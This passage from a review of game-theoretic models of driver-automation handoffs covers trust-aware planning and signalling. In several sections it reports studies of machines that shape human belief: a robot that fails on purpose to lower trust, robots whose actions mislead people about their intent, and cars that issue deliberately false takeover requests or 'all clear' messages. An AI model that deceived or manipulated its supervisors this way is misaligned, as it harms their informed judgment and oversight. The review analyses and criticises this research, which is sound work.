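This affects the paper's own car example, where the human's takeover cost is twice the automation's. An override is then worth trying only if p is at least 0.667, but Banik and Hovakimyan set p at 0.6. They report that Flip-Team reduces the worst-case cost by 18.65 per cent compared with leaving the automation in control throughout, a figure that needs to be recalculated with the correct rule. Even as printed, most of the reduction comes from having the human drive, because leaving the human in control throughout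 achieves 17.64 per cent. The human does well because the example gives them a controller that corrects errors more strongly than the automation's.

The simpler example shows how much the reliability of the override can matter. It has a minimum p of 0.636, and overriding first becomes the best choice at about p = 0.68. At p = 0.9, it is the best choice in 32 of the 40 time steps. A car with an unreliable override therefore depends on an agreed handoff. If p = 1, the driver can take over whenever d exceeds h, and the automation never needs to take part.

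### Timing the handoff at the roadworks

We compute the future costs V_A and V_H by working backwards, as in the steering game. In this example, the cost at the cones is 20 if the automation is still in control and 0 if the human is. Each second of driving adds 0.5 to the human's cost because it interrupts the film. The other numbers are as before, with p = 0.5 and one decision a second.

| Seconds to the cones | Gap d | Retain | Override | Agreed handoff | Cheapest |
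|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 5 | Agreed handoff |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 5 | Override |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.875 | 5 | Retain |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.625 | 5 | Retain |

With one second left, the gap is 20, and an agreed handoff for 5 is easily the best choice. A second earlier, the gap is only 4.5, because if the automation is still driving at the next step, the loss is limited to the 5 for a last-second handoff, and the human avoids 0.5 of driving. Earlier still, the gap shrinks further and the film continues. The plan is therefore to leave the car alone until two seconds before the cones, then try an override, and agree a handoff in the last second if that fails.

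No sensible designer would do this, because the simulator studies found that drivers need two to four seconds just to make a first input and may be vulnerable for 15 seconds or more after that. The model assumes instead that the human drives at full skill from the first step. Flip-Team allows the takeover cost h to vary with the situation, so a designer could set h very high for late takeovers, which would move the handoff earlier. But the designer has to supply those values, and the quality of the timing depends on their accuracy.

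### Shared goals, known costs and a rational driver

In Flip-Team, the driver and the automation have identical interests. In a real car, the driver may care more about finishing the film than the car's designers do. Suppose the driver's own cost of taking over is 4 instead of 2. With a gap of 5, an override is best according to the shared calculation, but this driver does best by leaving the car in control, because even an agreed handoff would cost 7. The software would then wait for an override that the driver has no reason to attempt.

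Flip Co-op includes a version of the game in which the players' goals partly differ. It relies on a potential function, a single function that matches the change in a player's cost whenever only that player changes strategy, so one calculation can serve both players. But when the human is driving, such a function exists only if both players agree on the gap between V_A and V_H, which is how much better one driver is than the other. They may differ on the cost of switching, but a person and a car are arguably most likely to differ on the gap.

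The players in a steering game don't need a common goal. Wang and colleagues, in their review of shared control, distinguish a Nash solution, in which both players choose at once, from a Stackelberg solution, in which one leads and the other follows. They class both as noncooperative because each player pursues its own objective. Shehmar and colleagues call their game cooperative, but they give each player a separate cost and solve for a Nash equilibrium, so the label doesn't imply a shared goal.

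A driver's cost function cannot be observed directly, so it has to be estimated. *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (2024) describes a method for doing this in real time from the driver's steering. However, different cost functions can produce the same steering. Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, work out the whole set of cost functions that would make an observed pair of strategies an equilibrium. They show that physical constraints on a system can make this set larger, and warn that researchers who leave the constraints out of a model may mistake their effects for preferences. Human behaviour is also noisy, and according to *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025), methods that allow for noise with more than one player remain largely unexplored.

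The driver's beliefs add to the ambiguity. In the one-number game, suppose software measures the driver's steering gain as 1. That gain implies a weight on error of 3 if the driver knows the automation is also steering with a gain of 1, but a weight of 1 if the driver thinks the automation is off. Software built on the assumption that the driver knows the mode would therefore overestimate the weight by a factor of three for a driver who wrongly thinks the automation is off.

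Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the steering games assume, at least when they can feel the other player's force. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player tried to achieve their own goal with little effort. The pairs mostly settled into Nash equilibria. When one person played both sides, one with each hand, they found cooperative solutions instead. This supports using Nash equilibrium to model two people pushing against each other, but it is much weaker evidence about a driver whose hands are off the wheel and who has to decide whether to steer at all.

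The switching games are more demanding for the driver, who would have to know the gap, the reliability of the override and both switching costs, and compare three expected values every second to follow the policy. Software could do the arithmetic and advise the driver, but then the model would have to include the driver's response to advice. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that p has to be estimated from real interventions and list experiments with people as future work.

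### A game without beliefs

All these models can calculate when the driver should have control and how quickly authority should shift, given the players' objectives and a description of how the car moves. But none can represent a car that changes what the driver believes, because the driver in the model already knows everything relevant.

On the road, a takeover request mainly serves to inform the driver, for example that the car can't get past the cones, but two game models of the handoff leave this out. In Flip-Team, the automation's request is half of a joint action. It makes the handoff certain if the driver also acts, but it gives the driver no information, because both players already know V_A. Shehmar and colleagues describe the automation's torque, which a driver can feel through the wheel, as implicit communication. In their equations, though, the driver already knows the automation's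 feedback law, so the torque conveys nothing new.

So two drivers with the same costs, in the same car on the same stretch of road, must act identically in these games, even if one has had three false alarms this week and the other none, because the model has no variable for that history. In the model, a firm tap on the brakes changes only the car's speed. These games therefore don't count as strategic automation, even though they use equilibrium and plan around the driver's actions.

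Suppose the true gap at the cones is 7, so an agreed handoff would be best, but the driver thinks the gap is 3. The driver stays idle, and under Flip-Team's rules a request from the automation alone changes nothing. The automation keeps driving at a cost of 7, when the handoff would have cost 5. A brake tap that would convince the driver that the gap is really 7 is worth making if it costs less than 2. The software can calculate this only if its state includes the driver's estimate of the gap and it has a rule for how the car's actions change that estimate. Researchers have added this in two ways, by inferring the driver's trust from behaviour and by giving the automation private information that its actions can reveal. With either addition, the software can also calculate when leaving the driver's estimate wrong would be advantageous.

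## How can automation change what a driver thinks it can do?

Software can account for a driver's beliefs by estimating how much the driver trusts the car and predicting how its own actions will change that trust. Robotics researchers have tested this idea on people, who interrupted a robot less when it did low-risk tasks first. Others have adapted the idea to cars, mostly in calculations and a few small simulator experiments.

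### Estimating trust and acting on it

The usual method is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which plans actions when part of the situation is hidden. The software assigns a probability to each hidden possibility, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected long-run result. Suppose a car with partial automation is approaching the cones, and its designers have built the following model (the numbers are invented).

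| Part of the model | In this example |
|---|---|
| State | The driver's trust, high or low (hidden), and the road ahead (known) |
| Observation | When a lorry merges, 10% of high-trust drivers and 60% of low-trust drivers take over |
| Transition model | Watching the car cope turns low trust into high 20% of the time; a warning turns high trust into low 70% of the time |
| Action | Show the warning "lane markings unclear", or show nothing |
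| Reward | −100 for a crash, −5 for a takeover, −1 for a warning |

The software starts with a 50 per cent probability that the driver's trust in the car is high. A lorry merges in front, the car makes room, and the driver doesn't intervene. High-trust drivers hold back more often than low-trust drivers, so the software raises the probability to 69 per cent. It then raises it to 75 per cent because the driver has just seen the car handle the merge.

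At the cones, a high-trust driver takes over 30 per cent of the time and a low-trust driver 90 per cent, so the software predicts a 45 per cent chance of a takeover. As in the earlier payoff example, the car has a 60 per cent chance of getting through alone, so the expected loss from leaving it in control is 40. Without the warning, the overall expected loss is about 24. The warning raises the chance of a takeover to 76 per cent and cuts the expected loss to about 14, so the car shows it. If the car were certain to get through, the expected loss would be 2.2 without the warning and 4.8 with it, so the car would not show it.

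This example accounts for effects only one step ahead. A full POMDP also includes later effects, such as needless takeovers on easy stretches after a warning has lowered the driver's trust. It may even select an action mainly because the driver's response will help estimate how much they trust the car.

### Bottles before the wine glass

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a POMDP to control a robot arm that cleared a table. Whenever the arm reached for an object, a person could let it carry on or step in and move the object themselves. The team scored points for each object:

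| | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To learn how trust changes, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 222 people online. For each object, participants decided whether to step in, then rated their trust from 1 to 7. In the resulting model, the new level of trust is α times the old level, plus β, plus a random error. The values of α and β depend on what has just happened, such as a success with a bottle.

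People's trust in the robot rose after it succeeded and fell after it failed, and the higher their trust had been, the further it fell. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or dropped slightly. Someone who distrusts the robot can therefore remain distrustful, because if they always step in, they never see it succeed.

Trust determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The chance that they let it carry on is then

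P = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × (points for success) + (1 − b) × (points for failure)

Raising b from 0.6 to 0.9 raises P from 14 to 86 per cent for the wine glass, but only from 65 to 71 per cent for a bottle. The robot therefore does best by handling the bottles while trust is low and leaving the glass until trust is high.

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a short-sighted one that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. Neither robot failed. In an online experiment, 201 people again watched videos, and they stepped in 54 per cent less often for the can and 31 per cent less often for the glass when the robot planned around trust. With a real arm and 20 people, interventions fell by 71 per cent for the glass and to zero for the can. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more in both experiments.

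People clearly responded to the order of the objects, but that doesn't show that estimating their trust helped. The experiments didn't test a fixed rule of taking the bottles first, which might have worked just as well. Adding trust also improved the model's predictions of people's choices only slightly. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −156.4 to −153.4, but the trust model had at least three more parameters. A common rule of thumb deducts one unit for each extra parameter, which makes the two models about equal.

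### Failing on purpose

High trust becomes a problem if the robot is likely to drop the glass. Chen and colleagues recalculated the plan with a 90 per cent chance of a drop. Leaving the glass to the robot then loses 7.8 points on average, so the team does better if the person steps in. They also let the robot fail deliberately and cut the reward for clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot has no reason to fail on purpose. If the person doesn't, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles, which lowers trust enough that the person will probably step in when it reaches for the glass.

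With the smaller reward for bottles, failing with all three loses at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of an intervention at the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, it would have to raise that chance by 38 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues learned from online participants how failures affect trust, but they tested this plan, with its deliberate failures, only in 10,000 simulated runs. The plan scored −1.36 points on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. Real people might react differently to a robot that drops three bottles in a row, especially if they suspect it is doing so on purpose.

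The model also represents trust as a single number, so when the robot fails with a bottle, modeled trust in everything else it does falls too. This is close to Bainbridge's objection that operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. Unlike the robot arm, which had no way to speak, a car can tell the driver that it can't handle the cones. This avoids the question of whether a car should ever fail on purpose.

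### Showing a real limit early

A robot can also lower people's expectations of it by attempting something it cannot do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this as a repeated game in which both players get the same points, but only the robot's software has the true payoffs. In each round the robot acts first, and the person responds with whatever seems best. With probability α, the person then learns the true payoffs for the action the robot just took, but not for its other actions.

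The researchers tested the model with another table-clearing task. The person put cups in a bin while the robot fetched two bottles. The robot would knock the bin off the table when it reached for the near bottle, unless the person had moved the bin. It could not lift the far bottle until the person emptied out the water.

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
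|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the near bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person has no reason to do more than clear the cups. If α is 0.9 and the robot tries for both bottles every time, the expected scores over three rounds are 0, 3.6 and 3.96, a total of 7.56. The total is 6.78 if the robot tries only for the near bottle and 6 if it stays idle. Over two rounds, staying idle would be best, with 4 points against 3.6 for trying for both bottles. Revealing a limit therefore lowers the score at first and raises the total only if the two work together for long enough.

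Sixty people played three rounds each. For comparison, the researchers programmed a second version of the robot on the assumption that people who learn one limit learn them all. It started with the near bottle and then went for both, but in one group of ten, six people hadn't emptied the far bottle by then. The robot that immediately revealed its limit scored 42 per cent more than this second version. It scored 52 per cent more in a version where the experimenter asked people what they had learned and entered the answer into the software.

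The experimenter told people that the motors had exceeded their limits and explained what that meant, so they didn't learn only by watching. Even so, 73 per cent responded correctly in the second round, fewer than the 90 per cent assumed in the model, though everyone did by the third.

The robots in both studies fail early. One tries to lift a full bottle and fails, which shows people a real limit. The other drops bottles deliberately to make people underestimate how well it handles them, so that they will be rightly wary of how it handles glass.

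The game also helps explain the San Antonio crash. The driver had probably never seen his car fail to slow for a stopped vehicle, and he wouldn't have learned about that limit from anything else the car did. A car can't safely demonstrate such a limit by failing, so drivers need another way to learn about it, such as the owner's manual.

### A display that adapts to trust and workload

A car can also influence trust through its display, without changing how it drives. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, modelled a hands-off car in a simulated city. The car could draw coloured boxes around other vehicles and pedestrians in the driver's view of the road. The boxes show what the car has detected but give the driver more to take in.

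The model has two hidden states, trust and workload, and each can be high or low. The software observes whether the driver has taken over and what they are looking at (the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the pavement or something else). Its reward is 1 when trust is high and the car is reliable, or when trust is low and the car is unreliable. The reward is −1 when trust and reliability don't match, and 0 when reliability is medium.

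Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from ten people, after excluding six others for poor eye tracking. In the fitted model, the boxes generally kept trust higher but also tended to raise workload. Under the best policy, the boxes always appeared when the car was unreliable. When the car was more reliable, they appeared mostly when workload was low, although they could be worth showing at high workload if pedestrians were present.

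The researchers computed this policy but did not test it with drivers, and there is reason to doubt it would calibrate their trust. In the model, a car that stops more than 15 metres before the line at a junction has high reliability, and one that stops less than 5 metres before the line, or beyond it, has low reliability. Stopping distance measures caution more than capability, and a driver couldn't learn from it whether the car can handle the cones.

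The trust estimate also adds little to what the car already detects. In the fitted model, low-trust drivers have always taken over and high-trust drivers almost never have, so the model cannot represent an uneasy driver who leaves the automation on. The model also plans only a short way ahead, because a reward one second away counts for just over a third as much as an immediate one.

The policy is also in tension with its reward. The reward penalises high trust in an unreliable car, yet the policy shows the boxes when the car is unreliable, which could keep trust high. Akash and colleagues argue that the extra information helps drivers make an informed decision. That may be true, but the reward doesn't measure how well informed a decision is.

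### A route that builds trust

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2022) applied Chen's approach to choosing a route. The study showed 100 people online videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Participants said whether they would take over and rated their trust after seeing what happened. Accounting for trust improved predictions of behaviour much more than in the table-clearing study, raising the log-likelihood from −446.8 to −359.4.

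The planner then chose a route where the driver would meet the truck first, the obstacle second and the pedestrian last. A planner that ignored trust chose a route with the pedestrian first and the truck last. Sheng and colleagues had 22 people try the routes in a driving simulator, 11 on each. Those on the trust-based route took over less, scored higher on the researchers' reward and answered a survey more positively. But the car didn't adapt to anyone along the way, so the study only compared two fixed routes.

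The higher scores are not evidence of greater safety, because the car never failed and manual driving always earned zero, so people who took over less scored more by design. The points for the pedestrian are the same as for Chen's wine glass: 3 if the car succeeds, −9 if it fails and 0 if the person takes over. If the car fails with probability f, leaving it in control earns 3 − 12f points on average, which is more than a takeover earns whenever f is below 25 per cent. Under this reward, leaving the car in control would score better than taking over even if the car failed to deal safely with one pedestrian in five.

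Sheng and colleagues also calculated routes with trust as a goal in itself. The route that maximised trust at the destination was longer than the shortest route. They note that a driver's trust at the end of a trip could influence whether the driver uses automated vehicles in future. A carmaker might want that trust to be high even if the car's abilities didn't justify it.

In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues used a planner that treated the driver's trust as a requirement of the trip. It looked for routes on which trust would never fall below 2 out of 7 and would probably be at least 6 by the end. They had 21 students drive both these routes and the shortest ones in a simulator. Drivers met the requirements on 85 per cent of the trust-aware drives and 77.5 per cent of the others, a difference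 of about three drives. Average trust was 4.60 on the trust-aware routes and 4.39 on the others.

In both simulator studies, the car's success didn't reliably build trust. Average trust on Sheng's trust-based route fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car handled both. Yu and colleagues found that repeatedly watching the car handle the same kind of event did not always build trust. Their participants suggested a simpler improvement, braking earlier for pedestrians.

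### Drivers who take over for other reasons

More recent work tries to model drivers individually. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, had 16 people use a conditionally automated car in a simulator. They could switch the automation on and off as they liked, and rated their trust, workload and the risk of an accident when the car stopped at certain junctions. Each of these three states follows the same kind of equation:

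x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·d(k) + c

Here x(k) is the state's value at second k, and d is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere. The constants a, b and c differ between people and between states. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below a second threshold, or workload is above a third. The nine constants and three thresholds make 12 numbers per driver, which the researchers could estimate from about eight minutes of driving.

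Trust, perceived risk or both determined whether most participants used the automation. Workload mattered for only one of them, probably because nobody had another task to do. If a driver takes over because roadworks look dangerous, a display designed to build trust may have no effect.

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) reports a later experiment with 20 people that estimated a range of possible values for each state instead of a probability. The method predicted whether drivers would use the automation up to a minute ahead, and did so better than a particle filter, a standard probabilistic method. The car did not act on these estimates, but the paper cites several studies, including one on Level 2 and Level 3 driving, in which automation that adapted to people's estimated states improved performance or safety.

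A single model for all drivers is likely to fit many of them badly. Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues built driver models from a large user study and found that the models differed significantly with people's demographics, the scenario and how much the car revealed (*Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

Drivers may also compare the car with themselves. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, trace this idea to a 1994 model by Lee and Moray:

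A(t) = φ·A(t−1) + A₁·(T − S) + A₂·B + error

A(t) is the share of the work that an operator leaves to the automation at time t. T is their trust in it, S is their confidence in doing the work themselves, and B is their bias towards manual control. The constant φ represents habit, and A₁ and A₂ set how much the other terms matter. An operator who rates their trust in the automation at 6 and their confidence in themselves at 8 will tend to do the work manually.

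Later experiments found exceptions, including people who relied on a system even though they trusted themselves more. Williams and colleagues therefore modelled trust and self-confidence as separate states that affect each other, using data from 340 people who played a game with automated assistance. They left the design of an adaptive system for future work. A confident driver might take over at the cones without distrusting the automation, and software that tracks only trust would wrongly count this as distrust.

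### What it means when nobody takes over

Software can also mistake a distracted driver for a trusting one. Suppose the driver in the first example does nothing while three lorries merge. If we ignore any change in trust along the way, the software would put the probability of high trust at 92 per cent. But if one driver in five is looking at a phone and never takes over, there is a 39 per cent chance after three merges that this driver is one of them, and a warning on the display may go unseen. Gaze data would help only if the monitoring is accurate, and in both Ford crashes the software rated the driver attentive.

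Drivers' trust ratings aren't enough to show whether they will intervene, because ratings and behaviour can differ. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people intervened less with the trust-planning robot than with the short-sighted one, but average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The researchers attribute this to early successes raising trust more than later ones. Some people let the short-sighted robot take the glass at the start, and its success raised their trust enough to offset the effect of other people's interventions on the group's average. The trust-planning robot would therefore suit a designer who wanted fewer interventions, but would offer little advantage to one who wanted higher ratings.

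Fewer interventions can mean better teamwork or worse supervision. The machines in Chen's and Sheng's experiments never failed, so every intervention was unnecessary and intervening less was an improvement. For the same reason, the results can't show whether people had become worse at supervising. But partial automation depends on the driver stepping in when the car is wrong. After ten easy merges, a driver may have learned to leave the car alone, and may do the same at the cones.

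In these models, the effect of a success, a failure or a display on trust also doesn't depend on why the driver thinks it happened. In the first example, the warning lowers a high-trust driver's trust 70 per cent of the time. If drivers find out that the car shows the warning whenever its software estimates that they trust the car too much, they may start to ignore the warning, and the 70 per cent figure would then no longer hold.

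## When will a driver believe the car's signals?

How a driver responds to a warning depends on what the driver thinks it means. In game theory, this is a signalling problem, where one player has information and another, who lacks it, draws conclusions from what the first one does. In theory, a car could get a rational driver to take over twice as often as necessary by mixing false requests with true ones. Simulator studies suggest that real drivers don't follow the theory closely, although few have tested false takeover requests directly.

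### What a request and a silence reveal

Suppose a car can't handle 30 per cent of the roadworks it meets. The driver knows this figure but can't tell which roadworks these are. The car's sensors can usually identify them, so the car requests a takeover at 90 per cent of them and, by mistake, at 10 per cent of the rest.

Out of 100 roadworks, the car then makes 27 justified requests and 7 false ones. A request should therefore raise the driver's belief that the car can't cope from 30 to 79 per cent (27 out of 34). This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The size of the change depends on how much more often the car makes requests at difficult roadworks than at easy ones, here nine times as often. If it made requests at 90 per cent of both, a request would leave the driver's belief at 30 per cent.

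Drivers can also learn from the car's silence, and will rely on it more as the car's requests get better. The car stays silent at 66 of the 100 roadworks and can't cope with three of those 66, so silence should lower the driver's estimate of the chance of failure to 4.5 per cent. In the earlier payoff example, the driver should take over if that chance is above 5 per cent. That driver would take over at every roadworks if the car never signalled, but with signals leaves the car in control whenever it is silent, including at the three roadworks where its sensors have missed the problem.

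According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in safety-related fields usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, so most alarms are false. People who experience many false alarms may trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry wolf effect.

### Choosing the rule in advance

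The false requests discussed so far were mistakes, but designers could also program a car with perfect sensors to make false requests deliberately. Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics, shows how much such requests could influence the driver. In this model, a sender commits to a signalling rule before learning the situation. The receiver knows the rule, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action that seems best. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) explains the model with a standard example about a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, and the same numbers can be applied to a car.

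As before, the car can't cope in 30 per cent of cases. This driver thinks a needless takeover is as bad as a missed one, so they take over when they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the car can't cope.

| When the car requests a takeover | Driver's belief after a request | Cases with a takeover | Cases with a needless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no requests | 0% | 0% |
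| Only when it can't cope | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Also in three-sevenths of safe cases | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Also in half of safe cases | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Three-sevenths of the 70 safe cases is 30, so the car makes 60 requests in every 100 cases, and half of them are justified. That is just enough to persuade the driver each time. With one more false request, the driver's belief that a request is justified would fall below 50 per cent, and the driver would ignore every request.

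No rule can achieve more than 60 per cent, because the driver's beliefs after each signal must average to the original 30 per cent. In *Pride and Prejudice*, which models lane changes, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this condition Bayesian plausibility. Here, of 100 cases, the driver's belief is 50 per cent in 60 and zero in the other 40, which averages 30 per cent. If the belief were at least 50 per cent in more than 60 cases, the average would exceed 30 per cent.

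Under the three-sevenths rule, the driver knows that half the requests are false but still has no reason to refuse one. The driver gains nothing from this rule. With no requests, the driver is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, by leaving the car in control when it can't cope. The rule replaces these errors with an equal number of needless takeovers. Under the truthful rule, the driver is never wrong.

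The false requests don't make the car safer either, since the truthful rule already produces a takeover whenever one is needed. They help only a designer who wants takeovers for some other reason, such as a manufacturer that prefers the driver to be in charge if anything goes wrong.

The same method can discourage takeovers. The driver with the 5 per cent threshold would normally take over at all the roadworks. Suppose the car displays "all clear" at every safe one and at 12 per cent of the unsafe ones. The message appears at about 74 of every 100 roadworks, including about four that the car can't handle. That keeps the risk after an "all clear" just under 5 per cent, so the driver leaves the car in control whenever the message appears.

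All of this depends on the car being committed to a rule for when it requests a takeover. If it could choose its message after sensing the road, and its payoffs favoured takeovers, it would make a request every time, and a driver who realised this would ignore the requests. Li and colleagues note that persuasion involves stronger commitment than a signalling game or cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. A car's code does commit it to a rule in one sense, but drivers can't inspect the code, and they experience few requests. A driver would need to pass a couple of hundred safe roadworks to tell a rule that makes false requests at three-sevenths of them from one that makes false requests at half.

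### When the driver doubts the rule

Peng and colleagues represent doubt with a number θ between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight a person gives to a signal:

belief = (1 − θ) × prior belief + θ × belief according to Bayes' rule

At θ = 1 the driver fully believes that the car follows the announced rule, and at θ = 0 the driver ignores the request. The table applies this formula to the takeover example. The last column shows the largest share of takeovers that any rule could produce if its designer knew θ exactly.

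| θ | Belief after a truthful request | Belief after a half-false request | Most takeovers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 46% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 40% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 35% | 0% |

A little doubt makes the three-sevenths rule fail. At θ = 0.8, a request no longer raises the driver's belief that the car can't cope to 50 per cent, so takeovers fall from 60 per cent of cases to none, and the driver leaves the car in control even when it can't cope. The truthful rule works until θ falls below about 0.29.

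Designers could allow for doubt by making fewer false requests. The best rule makes them in 35 per cent of safe cases at θ = 0.8 and in 18 per cent at θ = 0.5. But software that slightly overestimates θ would again get no takeovers. A designer who cares mainly about the dangerous cases therefore has a practical reason to keep requests truthful, besides any ethical one.

### A robot that does not ask

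Signals can also fail when both sides want the same thing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket. The supervisor on the floor can't see the damage and knows only that such a grab is hazardous 30 per cent of the time.

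The payoffs are averages over what might happen. If the shelf is sound, the grab is worth +430, mostly because it is likely to save time. If the bracket is broken, there is a 70 per cent chance that the stack topples (−1,000) and a 20 per cent chance that the item falls (−700), which makes the grab worth −840 on average. Stopping the robot is worth 0. For the supervisor, the expected value of letting it proceed is

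0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

The supervisor therefore trusts the robot, and would as long as the chance of a hazard was at most 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34.

The robot can ask the supervisor to review its plan, but the interruption carries a penalty of 100. Suppose the supervisor doesn't treat a request as evidence of a hazard, which Tong suggests could happen because nobody has explained when the robot asks or because the interface doesn't make it clear. The supervisor would then let the grab go ahead even if asked, so asking would incur the penalty without preventing the grab. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the load probably falls. Tong calls this avoidable harm because the supervisor would have stopped the grab if they'd had the robot's information.

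The remedy is for the robot to ask only when it has detected a hazard, and for both sides to understand this rule. A request then raises the supervisor's belief that there is a hazard from 30 to 100 per cent, and the supervisor stops the grab. The loss is 100 instead of an average of 840. In the model, the robot assigns a probability of one half to its supervisor minding accidents enough to stop it. Asking is worthwhile if that probability is above 100/840, or about 0.12. This threshold doesn't depend on how rare hazards are.

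Without the rule, a supervisor who trusted the robot less would do better. If hazards occurred 40 per cent of the time, the expected value of the grab would be −78, and a supervisor would stop the robot when asked without having to infer anything from the request. Avoidable harm arises when the robot's record is good enough that people let it continue by default. A driver is in the same position after an hour of faultless motorway driving.

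Tong also considers repeated rounds. The supervisor could learn from accidents, since in this example a stack topples only if the shelf is unsound. The robot could also make a request that the supervisor will ignore the first time, to change what the supervisor does next time. In that version the supervisor decides how to respond before seeing whether the robot has asked, so the first hazardous grab still goes ahead.

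A driver can override the car at any time, whereas Tong's supervisor can intervene only when the robot asks. That helps if the driver sees the cones or feels the car drift. But with the warehouse payoffs, a driver who has no evidence beyond the 30 per cent figure would still leave the car alone. Taking over at motorway speed is also risky, while stopping the robot carries no risk in the model.

### Actions that mislead people about intent

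People draw conclusions from how a machine moves, as well as from explicit messages such as requests and displays. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) observe that people tend to assume a robot is doing what is best for its objective. If it fetches one plate instead of two, they conclude that carrying two must be hard for it, and a robot that can predict this conclusion can exploit it.

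In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two trips. Each scores a point for every plate on the table and loses points for effort, which rises with the square of the number of plates carried in a trip. Only one of them can carry plates at a time.

| | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's effort cost | 2, then 2 | nothing | 2.4 | 4 |
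| Person infers it from the robot's actions | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

By carrying one plate, the robot makes carrying look harder for it than it is. The person then makes the second trip, and the robot gains 0.4 points while the person loses 2. In this model, a person who realises that the robot might be misleading them can't be fooled if they already think carrying is easy for it, so the robot carries all four plates. But a suspicious person who has no idea how hard carrying is for the robot still ends up making the second trip.

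Losey and Sadigh then simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it didn't care much about the goal and that they should take over. Both did better than if the robot had pushed the right way from the start. But if the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, pulling the wrong way could waste effort and leave the robot worse off.

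They also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a virtual pendulum with a robot's help. In five trials the robot always helped. In five others it began by unbalancing the pendulum, because its designers also wanted the person to be more involved. People did significantly more of the work in these trials, but the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less time.

The volunteers also misread the robot when it began by unbalancing the pendulum. On a 7-point scale, they rated the idea that it wanted to keep the pendulum upright at 3.45, compared with 5.60 when it always helped. Yet they felt they understood its aims about equally well in both cases, with ratings of 5.05 and 5.45 respectively, so people can evidently be wrong about a machine's intent without feeling unsure.

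The experiment used a simple rule inspired by the theory, so it doesn't show that a robot could plan such deception for itself by modelling a person's beliefs. It is also a poor guide to how drivers would react. A car that drifted towards the edge of its lane to get its driver to steer might succeed, but the driver would more likely suspect a fault than a difference in goals. The driver would then think the car less capable, and might switch the automation off for good.

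### Persuading the drivers of other cars

Researchers have applied Bayesian persuasion to vehicles, but mostly to influence the drivers of other cars. In *Bayesian Persuasive Driving* (Peng and Tomizuka, 2018), an automated car signals through its position and speed, which a nearby driver uses to judge how cautious it is. If the car seems assertive, the other driver gives more weight to safety and less to their own plans. The car chooses movements that minimise a combined cost function for both vehicles. Peng and Tomizuka tested this in simulated traffic.

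Peng and colleagues (2025) model a junction where an automated car and a human driver arrive together. The driver initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the car will go first, and will wait if that belief reaches 40 per cent. The car can edge forward as a signal. The best rule is to edge forward every time it intends to go and about 22 per cent of the time when it intends to wait. The driver then waits in about 38 per cent of encounters, compared with 20 per cent if the car signalled only when it was going.

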